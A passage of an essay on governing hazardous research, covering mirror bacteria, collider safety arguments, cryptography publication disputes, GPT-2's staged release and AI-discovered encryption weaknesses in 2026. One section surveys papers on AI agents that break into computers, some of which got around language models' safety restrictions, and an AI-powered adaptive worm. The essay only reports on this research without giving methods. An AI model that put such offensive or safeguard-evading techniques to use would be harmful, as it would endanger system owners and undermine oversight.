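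The signatories also had time. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that mirror bacteria could exist within 10 to 30 years. No group was about to publish, and nobody had to give up a finished result, whereas Joliot would have had to. But when the technology is this far off, critics can reasonably say that scientists know too little to write good rules, and the time estimates may be wrong. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argued that sufficiently powerful AI could bring mirror bacteria considerably closer. The same year, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness that could grow and divide for a few generations.

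Scientists had little financial or practical reason to resist. The known American grants were small, no company depended on mirror bacteria, and chemists could supply most of the promised benefits in other ways. Jonathan Jones, a plant scientist who signed the warning, said in The Sainsbury Laboratory's *TSL Scientists Advise on Plant Risks of "Mirror Bacteria"* that researchers could refrain "without sacrificing any important scientific research". Fouchier and Kawaoka, by contrast, considered their influenza experiments necessary for public health.

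The dispute over mirror ribosomes suggests how much these conditions matter. Zhu's laboratory is already working on one, drug developers hope to benefit, and there may be no other good way to make large mirror proteins. Many scientists who agree about whole mirror organisms disagree about mirror ribosomes, although both discussions concern the same danger.

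## Particle colliders: how much risk knowledge for its own sake can justify

In April 1969 the physicist Robert Wilson asked a US congressional committee to fund a new particle accelerator in Illinois. Senator John Pastore asked whether it would help with national security, and Wilson said that it would not. Perricone's *Some Words of Wilson* quotes him comparing the accelerator to good painting, sculpture and poetry, and saying that the new knowledge would not directly help to defend the country, "except to make it worth defending". Congress funded the machine, and the laboratory is now called Fermilab.

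Thirty years later, some people feared that newer accelerators could destroy the Earth. Sinsheimer had worried about knowledge that people were not ready to have, but here the feared danger was in running the experiment, and nobody worried that anyone would misuse the results. Physicists mainly offered knowledge, while influenza researchers had promised a vaccine or a drug, so this case shows what knowledge alone can justify when there is a small chance of catastrophe.

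### Strangelets, black holes and vacuum decay

The first dispute concerned the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, built to smash gold nuclei together. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) suggest in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that the alarm began with a comment in *Scientific American* in July 1999. In it, the theorist Frank Wilczek compared *strangelets* to ice-nine, a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact.

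A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing three types of quark, while protons and neutrons contain only two. A strangelet with a negative charge would attract atomic nuclei, which are positive, and might absorb them and grow. In the worst case it would sink to the centre of the Earth and turn the planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

Brookhaven had four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, review the danger. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* listed four conditions for a disaster: strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough, the stable kind would have to be negatively charged, and collisions between nuclei would have to produce it. They thought each condition unlikely and knew of no plausible reason to expect the last.

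They also considered *vacuum decay*, in which a violent collision would push empty space into a state of lower energy. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. The remaining fear was that a black hole would swallow the Earth, but they calculated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be about 10^22 times too weak to matter.

Black holes became the main worry at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a more powerful machine in a 27-kilometre tunnel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Some theories add extra dimensions of space, which would make gravity much stronger at very short distances, so that particle collisions could produce tiny black holes. Physicists expected any such black hole to evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, but nobody had ever observed this happening.

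### The cosmic-ray argument

Physicists could not sensibly test the collider's safety by running it, so they looked for natural collisions of the same kind. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, constantly hit planets and stars, and some have far more energy than any collider can produce. Jaffe and colleagues cited an estimate that about 10^47 comparable collisions had occurred in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached the Earth. RHIC would add about 2 × 10^11. Since none of the natural collisions had triggered vacuum decay, Jaffe and colleagues put the chance that RHIC would do so below 2 in 10^36.

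CERN's safety group used the same argument for the LHC. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that more than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the LHC's energy had struck the Earth since it formed, equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC research programmes.

The Earth's survival of cosmic-ray collisions is weak evidence that the slower products of a collider would be safe. A cosmic ray hits something nearly at rest, so whatever it produces flies on at almost the speed of light. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, and the products can be nearly stationary. A fast strangelet would probably break up before it could do any harm, and a fast black hole without electric charge could pass straight through the Earth.

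Dar and colleagues based their risk estimate on cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Any slow strangelets from these collisions would end up inside new stars and make them explode, but astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy every thousand years. From this they calculated that the chance of one gold collision making a dangerous strangelet was at most 10^-19. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^10 collisions a year for ten years, so the total chance of disaster was at most 2 × 10^-8, or one in 50 million. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that this limit would fail if strangelets lasted long enough to destroy the Earth but decayed before they reached a star.

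*Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) applied similar reasoning to black holes, assuming for the sake of argument that they would neither evaporate nor carry a charge. If extra dimensions affected gravity only at distances below about 20 nanometres, a black hole trapped in the Earth would take longer than the Sun's lifetime to grow. If the effect reached further, growth could be much faster; *The end of the world at the Large Hadron Collider?* (Peskin, 2008) mentions thousands of years.

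But in that case cosmic rays would also have made such black holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars, the remains of dead stars. These are so dense that even a neutral black hole would stop inside them and destroy them much sooner than it could destroy the Earth. Yet astronomers know of many that are more than a billion years old. CERN's safety group adopted this argument and concluded that black holes presented "no conceivable danger".

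### An expected 120 deaths

Dar and colleagues called their limit "safe and stringent" and concluded that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. The physicist Adrian Kent disagreed in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003). He multiplied the limit, 2 × 10^-8, by the world's population of 6 billion and got 120 expected deaths. If the risk were as high as the limit allowed, running the machine for 500 million years would make a catastrophe likely.

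The 120 deaths are an upper limit, not an estimate. Kent acknowledged that the true risk was zero if current theory was correct. But Dar and colleagues had presented the limit as reassuring in itself, so Kent asked whether people would accept the experiment if the risk were exactly that high. He thought it clear that no government would approve a physics experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public. Most people would consider a small chance of killing everyone at least as bad as certainly killing 120 people, if the expected number of deaths were the same.

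De Rújula thought it "absurd" to multiply the probability of a collider disaster by the world's population. A risk of one in 50 million sounds trivial, since it is about an American's chance of dying in a shark attack in any given year, but a collider disaster would kill everyone.

Counting future generations makes the figure far larger. If ten billion people live on the Earth at any time, each for a century, about 10^17 people will live during the next billion years. One fifty-millionth of that is two billion. Kent admitted that it is hard to say who suffers a loss if these people never exist. But even if their lives count for only a hundred-thousandth as much as present ones, they add the equivalent of 20,000 deaths to the 120.

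To find an acceptable level of risk, Kent looked at British policy on nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the yearly risk of killing about five people below one in a million. The equivalent risk of killing everyone on Earth is about one in 10^15 a year. The upper bound on RHIC's risk was about two million times higher.

Some people involved in decisions at Brookhaven and CERN preferred to compare the risk with that of asteroids, which have perhaps a one in a billion chance of wiping out humanity in any year. On this view, an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural one. Kent replied that an industry could not excuse killing 10,000 people a year by pointing out that many more die naturally. This seems right, because a risk that people cannot easily avoid does not justify adding one that they can.

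Jaffe and colleagues had also misjudged what their numbers meant. In the first version of their review, in 1999, they said that limits as high as about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism they removed the phrase, and in the revised version of 2000 they declined to decide what risk is acceptable. They stressed that they relied mainly on theoretical arguments, which Kent did not try to assess. But he understood that the US government had approved RHIC partly on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

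### When the safety argument is wrong

Even a very small limit is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed this with a standard formula from probability theory:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe, and A means that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The second term is the chance that the argument is unsound, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe in that case.

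Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. There is also a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is unsound, and a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. This adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the risk, making the total about 1,000 times the report's estimate.

A one in 1,000 chance of serious error is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Physicists also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb released about 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8 because its designers had overlooked a reaction.

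The safety case for RHIC contained a mistake too. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. They would therefore see a surviving Earth whether such disasters were impossible or just rare enough to have spared a few planets. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this by using the date the Earth formed, since if such disasters were common, observers would probably live on planets that had formed earlier.

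4gravitons' blog post *LHC Black Hole Reassurance* (2024) describes a smaller error. The blogger had calculated that a black hole without Hawking radiation would not even double in size before the stars burned out, but the calculation counted only matter that fell directly into the hole. A friend then found Giddings and Mangano's much more careful analysis. The blogger's conclusion that the LHC was safe held up, even though the original argument for it was wrong.

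These examples also show why P(X|not A) matters. If an engineer makes an arithmetic mistake when proving that a bridge is safe, the bridge will usually stay up anyway. After correcting the RHIC argument, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below one in 10^12 a year, lower than the original limit. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests that the chance of an error in the LHC assessment might be one in 10 or one in 100, and that this accounts for most of the upper limit on the risk. But most errors would not make the Earth any less safe, so the actual risk could be far smaller. Ord and colleagues admit that P(X|not A) is the hardest part of the formula to estimate, and their figure of one in 1,000 was only an illustration.

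Physicists can also reply that they had more than one argument. If a second argument also has a one in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and the errors are independent, both will fail only once in a million cases. With the same chance of catastrophe if both fail, the risk from unsound arguments falls from one in a million to one in a billion. Ord and colleagues accept this reply and praise Giddings and Mangano for taking this approach. Giddings and Mangano argue first that black holes should evaporate. If they don't, most of those made by cosmic rays should keep a charge and stop inside the Earth or the Sun, which have survived. If they are neutral as well, dangerous ones should have destroyed the dense stars, which still exist.

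But the arguments are not completely independent, as Kent had pointed out about RHIC. Inferences from astronomy also rely on physical theory, so one mistaken theory could undermine several arguments at once. If the chance of such a shared mistake is one in 100,000, the second term can't fall below one in 100 million, however many similar arguments physicists add. Giddings and Mangano reduced this problem by basing their growth calculations on well-tested physics at distances much larger than the black hole.

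A common objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses this problem, usually called "Pascal's mugging". Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to cause a catastrophe, so not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous. This answer works for pencils, but people had described specific ways colliders could cause a catastrophe, and somebody had to decide when the evidence against them was good enough.

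### Who judged the risk

Nearly all the people who decided were particle or nuclear physicists. RHIC's four reviewers came from universities rather than Brookhaven, but they belonged to the field whose researchers wanted the machine. CERN's management commissioned the 2008 report, and four of its five authors worked at CERN, including Mangano, whose paper with Giddings supplied much of the argument. A panel of five other physicists then checked the report and the paper, according to the CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*. CERN Courier called the panel independent, but it reported to a committee that advises CERN's governing council.

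Physicists were probably the only people who could have done the calculations. They were also risking their own lives, and Peskin joked that his colleagues were planning sabbaticals in Geneva instead of moving to Melbourne. This is good evidence that they were sincere. But sincere people can share a mistake, and Jaffe and colleagues were presumably sincere about their comfortable margin of error. Kent argues in his companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, that someone should be assigned to look for flaws in the safety case. He also wanted people to agree on an acceptable level of risk before anyone knew whether a particular experiment would meet it.

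Opponents went to court, but no court assessed the physics for itself. *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009) reports that Swiss courts dismissed a suit because a treaty gives CERN immunity, and that the European Court of Human Rights sent an e-mail refusing to intervene, without giving reasons. In Hawaii, Judge Helen Gillmor wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but she dismissed a suit against the US government in September 2008 because she had no jurisdiction.

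The appeal in that case failed in August 2010, when the Ninth Circuit held in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) that a speculative fear of future harm does not give anyone the right to sue. The court added that the US government had no control over CERN. Germany's constitutional court rejected another complaint that year, finding that the woman who brought it could not explain coherently how the disaster would happen, according to *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010). A later German ruling, described in Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*, relied on CERN's own safety reports.

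Each decision was legally reasonable, but together they left only CERN and its member governments to judge a risk to everyone. Johnson proposes that judges who cannot evaluate the physics should examine the process behind the risk assessment, including whether the assessors were biased or careless and how likely their theories were to change. A judge who knew no physics could have noticed that the RHIC reviewers had withdrawn their reassuring language.

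### Knowledge as a good in itself

Wilson's defence of accelerators does not depend on any practical use. Many people agree that understanding the universe is valuable in itself, and societies spend billions on it, but they do not treat its value as unlimited. In 1993 Congress cancelled a larger collider in Texas, mostly because of its cost. If money can outweigh this knowledge, so can lives. A catastrophe would also end all research and leave nobody to remember the results, so even someone who cared only about knowledge would want to avoid it.

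Delay also does less harm when the goal is knowledge. A delayed vaccine may come too late for some patients, but physicists can usually make the same discovery a year later. In September 2008 a faulty electrical connection tore part of the LHC from its concrete floor and delayed the first collisions by more than a year. This was expensive for a laboratory with a yearly budget of over $900 million, and frustrating for young physicists who needed results, but physicists still found the Higgs boson, the machine's main target, in 2012. A similar delay for a better safety review would have been tolerable, although an indefinite one would have meant giving up the knowledge.

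The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi offered a different defence in his 1962 essay *The Republic of Science*. He compared scientists to people solving a huge jigsaw puzzle, each choosing the next piece after seeing what the others have done. He argued that a central authority would direct them less effectively because no one person understands the whole. He concluded that scientists should govern themselves, with specialists in neighbouring fields checking one another's work.

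The collider dispute partly supports Polanyi. Kent, Tegmark and Bostrom found mistakes in published arguments and criticized them openly, without any government ordering them to. But they did so after Brookhaven had publicly reassured people, and Tegmark and Bostrom did so five years after the experiments began. Polanyi's argument is also about who can best choose problems and judge results, so it does not give scientists the right to decide how much risk other people should bear.

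The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) that there is no absolute right to free inquiry. In his view, which questions matter depends on human interests, so research should reflect what citizens would choose together after learning about the options and one another's needs. He also argued that scientists should sometimes refrain from research that is likely to make disadvantaged people worse off, though he doubted that legal bans would help. Applying his approach to colliders would mean asking informed citizens how much risk they would accept in return for discovering the Higgs boson. Citizens were not consulted in this way about the LHC, though they might well have approved it.

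The philosopher Heather Douglas focused on individual responsibility in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009). She argued that scientists are not exempt from everyone's duty not to be reckless or negligent. They must consider the foreseeable consequences of their work, including those of being wrong, but they are not to blame for what no reasonable colleague could have foreseen. If they want to leave these questions to others, they must accept much closer supervision.

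On this view, Jaffe and colleagues could not avoid judging what risk was acceptable. They declined to set a limit but wrote that they saw "no reason to delay" RHIC, which makes sense only if the remaining risk is low enough. They could instead have stated the physics and left the decision to someone else, or defended a particular limit.

### Unforeseen benefits and unforeseen harms

The most familiar practical argument for curiosity-driven research is that it may have uses nobody can predict. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American research during the Second World War, made this case to the president in *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945). He described basic research as a fund of knowledge from which practical uses are drawn, and noted that important discoveries often come from work done for very different purposes. At CERN, for example, Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web in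 1989 to help manage information from large projects such as the proposed LHC.

Kent accepted that a collider might lead to an unforeseen discovery of great value. The chance could be small and still be large compared with one in 10^15. But an unforeseen discovery could also cause great harm, and a defender who counts only the possible benefit assumes that the benefit outweighs the harm. Suppose an experiment has a one in a million chance of leading to something that saves a billion lives, which is worth 1,000 expected lives. If it has the same chance of leading to something that kills a billion people, the expected benefit and harm cancel out. If the harm is half as likely as the benefit, the net gain is 500 expected lives, not 1,000.

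The usual reply is that science has done far more good than harm so far. This is a fair reason to expect a net benefit from research in general, but weaker support for an experiment that might destroy the world. People can only look back on a history in which no such experiment has gone wrong, because otherwise nobody would be left to look back. An average over ordinary research also includes thousands of projects that could never have caused a catastrophe.

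A benefit counts in favour of taking a risk only if a safer course would lose it. Berners-Lee invented the Web two decades before the LHC's first collision, so a longer safety review of the collider would not have prevented the Web's invention. Kent suggested that Brookhaven could have done more theoretical work, and perhaps some cautious experiments to test the new physics, before running RHIC at full power. That work might also have led to unexpected discoveries, and it would have reduced the uncertainty about the danger.

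## AI findings withheld or reviewed before publication

In cryptography, the mathematics of keeping messages secret, publication can itself be dangerous, since anyone who reads how to break a code can try it. Physicists could publish every calculation about the colliders because the feared danger was in running them. AI systems now discover methods for breaking codes, and the companies that own the systems choose whom to tell first. In November 2026, Anthropic showed some results on encryption to outside experts two weeks before publishing them. Two days after publication, the US government revealed that AI companies had privately told it about other discoveries. Academic cryptographers had a related dispute with the government in the 1970s, but then the government was asking to see their work.

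### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

Until the 1970s the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects government communications, had little competition from universities. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published *New Directions in Cryptography*, which showed how two people who had never met could agree on a secret key while others listened. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical system, now called RSA, and offered their paper to anyone who sent a stamped envelope.

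In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to a professional society of engineers, warning that publishing and presenting cryptography research might break arms-export rules. He said he was writing as a private citizen, and a Senate committee later found that the agency had not prompted the letter. It still worried universities. MIT stopped mailing the RSA paper for several months. At a conference that October, Hellman presented two students' results himself because Stanford's lawyers thought the university could defend a professor more easily than a student.

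NSA officials also told the National Science Foundation, which paid for much of the research, that only NSA had the authority to fund cryptography. The foundation found no law giving NSA this exclusive authority but agreed to ask the agency for comments on proposals. In 1980 the foundation told Adleman that it would not pay for part of his project because NSA wanted to fund it. Adleman did not want NSA's money because he feared the agency would then control what he could publish. The foundation eventually relented.

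NSA's director, Bobby Inman, wanted some form of review before publication. At his request, the American Council on Education convened a study group, which in February 1981 recommended trying a voluntary system in which authors would send NSA their manuscripts. If NSA wanted cuts, it would explain why as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five. NSA's director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose three from the National Academy of Sciences' nominees. Authors and journals could ignore the advice. One member of the group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented because he thought any restraint on the research unnecessary. The government had briefly put a secrecy order on one of his inventions in 1978.

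Some authors submitted papers to NSA, which seldom objected. But those who didn't faced no penalty, and the practice faded during the 1980s. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented in 1977. When NSA objected, Xerox agreed not to publish it, but a reviewer gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it online. By the 1990s the government was mostly trying to control exports of encryption software instead.

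A stricter system probably would not have kept the main ideas secret for long. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, discovered them between 1970 and 1974, and academics found them independently within a few years, even though GCHQ told nobody outside government until 1997. Banks and shops later built online commerce on these methods, a benefit that a reviewer in 1977 concerned with foreign codes would have had little reason to consider.

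### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could plausibly continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. The company reviewed the work itself and feared that people would use the model for spam, impersonation and fake news. It published a paper and a small version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), but withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version, the training data and the training code. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, calls this the canonical example of using time as a policy instrument.

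In August, before OpenAI's nine-month delay ended, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own model of the same size. Training it took about $50,000 worth of computing. They had already learned from OpenAI's paper that a known design would work much better with more text and more parameters. In Bostrom's terms, OpenAI had published the idea hazard and withheld the data hazard, as NSABB had wanted to do with the bird flu papers.

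When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Outside researchers had found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, but had not seen this happen on any scale. In May 2024, when people had far better models, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert influence campaigns that used its products, and that none seemed to have gained much of an audience by using them. The fear of propaganda looks exaggerated for a model as weak as GPT-2. But machine-written text is hard to recognize, so some misuse could have gone unnoticed, and nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model in February 2019.

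### Attackers, defenders and patches

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked when publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would prevent the misuse. A paper helps attackers only if they can apply the knowledge and would not have got it anyway. The same is true of defenders, but they also need a remedy. The balance therefore depends on how many people will look for a remedy once they know about the problem, whether a good one exists, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it.

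In software security, disclosure is usually the better choice. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the company responsible, often gives it about 90 days to fix the product, and then publishes. The deadline pushes slow companies to act, and a company can send a fix to millions of machines at little cost. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against simply copying this practice, because many harmful uses of AI exploit people and institutions instead of software. A software update can't stop readers from believing a model's convincing lies. Programs that detect machine-written text may help, but people can learn to evade them.

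This argument is persuasive for a model like GPT-2 but less so for an AI system that finds ordinary software flaws, which companies can repair as usual. The framework also doesn't specify how much each factor should count, so two people could agree on every factor and still disagree about whether to publish.

In a model from July 2026, Commey compares how quickly adversaries and defenders find substitutes when a developer withholds a powerful AI model. A spy agency might steal the withheld model, buy access through an intermediary or use a rival's product. Many defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain free software, have fewer options. Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant yearly rate λ, so its chance of having one after *t* years is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). In the baseline case, the rate is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, who wait 1.05 years on average,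 and 0.70 for defenders, who wait 1.43 years.

After one year of restriction, the adversaries have a 61% chance of possessing a substitute and the defenders have a 50% chance. Immediate release would have raised both to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for the adversaries and 50 for the defenders. In this model, restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access exactly when they acquire substitutes at a higher rate than the defenders do.

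This does not settle whether to release the model. Unskilled attackers have almost no chance of finding a substitute, so releasing the model gives them nearly its full benefit. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Commey compared four policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, and found that each was best under some assumptions.

One of the four policies gives selected defenders a head start. It works only if they finish their repairs before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose defenders need six months on average (a rate of 2 a year) and the head start also lasts six months. With Commey's baseline rate of 0.95 a year for adversaries, the chance of success is 2/2.95 × (1 − e^(−2.95 × 0.5)), or about 52%. A three-month head start reduces it to about 35%.

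The main assumption is that the rates are constant and the two groups find substitutes independently. But one event may give both groups a substitute on the same day, as the Brown students' release did. A developer could still use the model to identify what to estimate, but would need to get the estimates from other sources.

### What authors do about misuse

Papers on AI agents that break into computer systems show how researchers handle these choices when the decision is their own. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026) reviewed 54 such papers from 2023 to 2026. Of these, 31 acknowledged that others could misuse the work, but only 7 of the 31 reported a concrete countermeasure, such as limiting access to the code or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Precautions for the experiment itself, such as isolating the test network, were much more common, appearing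 in 49 papers. Nine papers involved getting around a language model's safety restrictions, and none of them mentioned telling the company that made the model.

The count of 7 may be a little low. Happe and Cito counted withholding code as a countermeasure only if the authors gave security as the reason, and 23 papers did not mention whether their code was available. Some of those authors may have withheld it for security, though others probably never got round to releasing anything. If all 23 papers are counted as withholding code for security, and general security advice also counts as a countermeasure, 38 of the 54 papers include at least one.

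*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) went through a fuller review. The researchers found that AI could power a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) that adapts to each new target. Before making the paper public, they consulted several university offices and told Canadian government bodies about the threat. These conversations influenced how they contained the work, what they published and who could access the program. They withheld some details after considering whether other researchers could still understand the threat without them. The university is setting up a process through which vetted researchers can request the program.

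This is much more than most of the 54 papers report, but Guan and colleagues mainly sought advice. They concluded for themselves that the benefits outweighed the risks, and they do not mention any office that could have overruled them.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a more formal procedure, in which researchers would choose a level on a "disclosure ladder".

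| Level | Who gets what |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Everyone gets the code, the results and, where the law allows, the data |
| L1, public with redactions | Everyone gets the work without the parts that would help misusers, and can read why those parts are missing |
| L2, controlled access | Vetted outsiders get the sensitive material under an agreement |
| L3, delayed release | Everyone learns at once that the material exists and why it is restricted, and gets it when the risk has fallen |

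A committee would approve each restriction. It would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and an outside expert. The committee would have to write down who might misuse the material, how much harm was likely, whether milder measures would work, which level of restriction it chose and when it would reconsider. Its members would sign a public record of the restriction. Anyone could appeal to a new committee, and at least half of that committee's members would have to be people who took no part in the original decision.

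The public record and the appeal are the most useful parts of the scheme, because without them a researcher could cite safety to hide weak results or protect a commercial lead. The ladder separates L2, which concerns who may see the material, from L3, which concerns when, but a sensible plan might use both. The lead researcher also sits on the committee, although an interested party should perhaps give evidence instead of voting. Navaie designed the scheme for research on AI safety, but some of the most sensitive findings come from people testing what AI can do.

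### Anthropic's lattice results

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on problems that a large quantum computer could solve. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has therefore adopted replacements. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

Anthropic has been using its Claude models to look for weaknesses in cryptography. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that was still a candidate for a NIST standard. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026), the company had outside academics check the findings, sent advance copies to government and industry, and coordinated the announcement with HAWK's developers. This was close to normal practice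 in software security. It suited the case because a known team was responsible for the scheme and no production system was affected.

On 30 November Anthropic published four more papers, reporting results that an unreleased Claude model had found. One proved that a quantum computer could solve certain problems about structured lattices much faster than previously known. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use such lattices because their regular structure makes encryption more efficient. The other papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but offer an attacker less to exploit.

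The new attack runs in *quasi-polynomial* time. As a simplified example, suppose an attack on a lattice of size *n* takes *n*^(log₂ *n*) steps. Doubling *n* from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2^64 to 2^81, or about 130,000 times. If the attack took 2^*n* steps, doubling *n* would multiply the number of steps by 2^256. Making the lattice larger therefore adds much less security than cryptographers had believed.

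But the real attack has far larger exponents than this example. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel, calculated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks, which are also impractical, would need much less work. The standards also keep *n* fixed at 256 and gain security by combining more lattice components, so their larger versions don't have the larger *n* that would favor the new attack.

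The panel expected the attack to improve soon, but did not know whether the improvements would ever threaten the standards. It recommended continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. It also asked AI companies to publish what they had tried without success. Anthropic had reported finding no better attack on unstructured lattices, which the panel treated as meaningful evidence that these lattices are secure. Defenders would lack such evidence if companies published only their successful attacks.

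### Two weeks of rumours

Several of the panel's members received the results on 16 November. Anthropic also gave drafts to the US government. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that other researchers heard of the finding after a mid-month lattice workshop at MIT, and that three independent researchers who had reviewed the work described it to NPR anonymously before its release. Nadim Kobeissi, an applied cryptographer, also had a copy, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026).

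Most people had only rumours. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, mentions false claims on social media that RSA had been broken. On 29 November the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed, posted a hash of the main paper's title, which let people check guesses at the title without revealing it. By the next morning someone had worked out the title, which gave away the central result, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. Hours before the papers came out, two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*.

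Critics blamed Anthropic for the alarm. Kobeissi asked why it had been left to "random folks like me" to reassure cryptocurrency owners. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, thought the commentators should have waited for the disclosure. Both have a point. Two weeks is a short time to check a surprising proof, and the delay let the panel publish its assessment along with the papers. But once the rumours had spread, Anthropic could have announced that the result did not affect any system in use. That announcement would have helped an attacker very little.

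A company can give such reassurances only when they are true, so if it always denies harmless rumours, people will learn to treat its silence as a warning. It could avoid this by promising in advance to announce the existence of every serious finding within a fixed time, as Navaie proposes for delayed release.

### The discoveries that remain secret

On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds: AI firms disclosed ‘recent discoveries’ on cryptography*, 2026). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged a faster move to post-quantum systems. Anthropic, Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle supported this advice in a joint statement (Anthropic, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, 2026).

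On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that this was a new and valid discovery, separate from the lattice papers that many people had assumed it was about. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the centre had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the attack needed a quantum computer. Mowshowitz attributes the unpublished advances to both OpenAI and Anthropic.

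That evening NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's reported results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organizations to speed up their move to these standards, starting with high-risk systems. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST named no affected algorithm and that its reassurance seems to cover only the published work.

The agencies' advice also gave clues to the secret, because it is hard for a government to tell people which encryption methods to replace without suggesting which ones are weak. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the list of methods NSA wanted removed that the hidden attack might affect a common type of elliptic-curve encryption and might run on ordinary computers. On 3 December Google and Mozilla announced that they would move away from one such curve. Flerov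 had made a similar inference in 1942 from what American physicists stopped publishing.

Cryptography is a difficult case for Shevlane and Dafoe's framework because a remedy exists but takes years to deploy. According to MeriTalk, US agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems set up keys, and until 2035 to convert the rest. Adversaries can also copy encrypted data today and read it later, and upgrades will not protect those copies.

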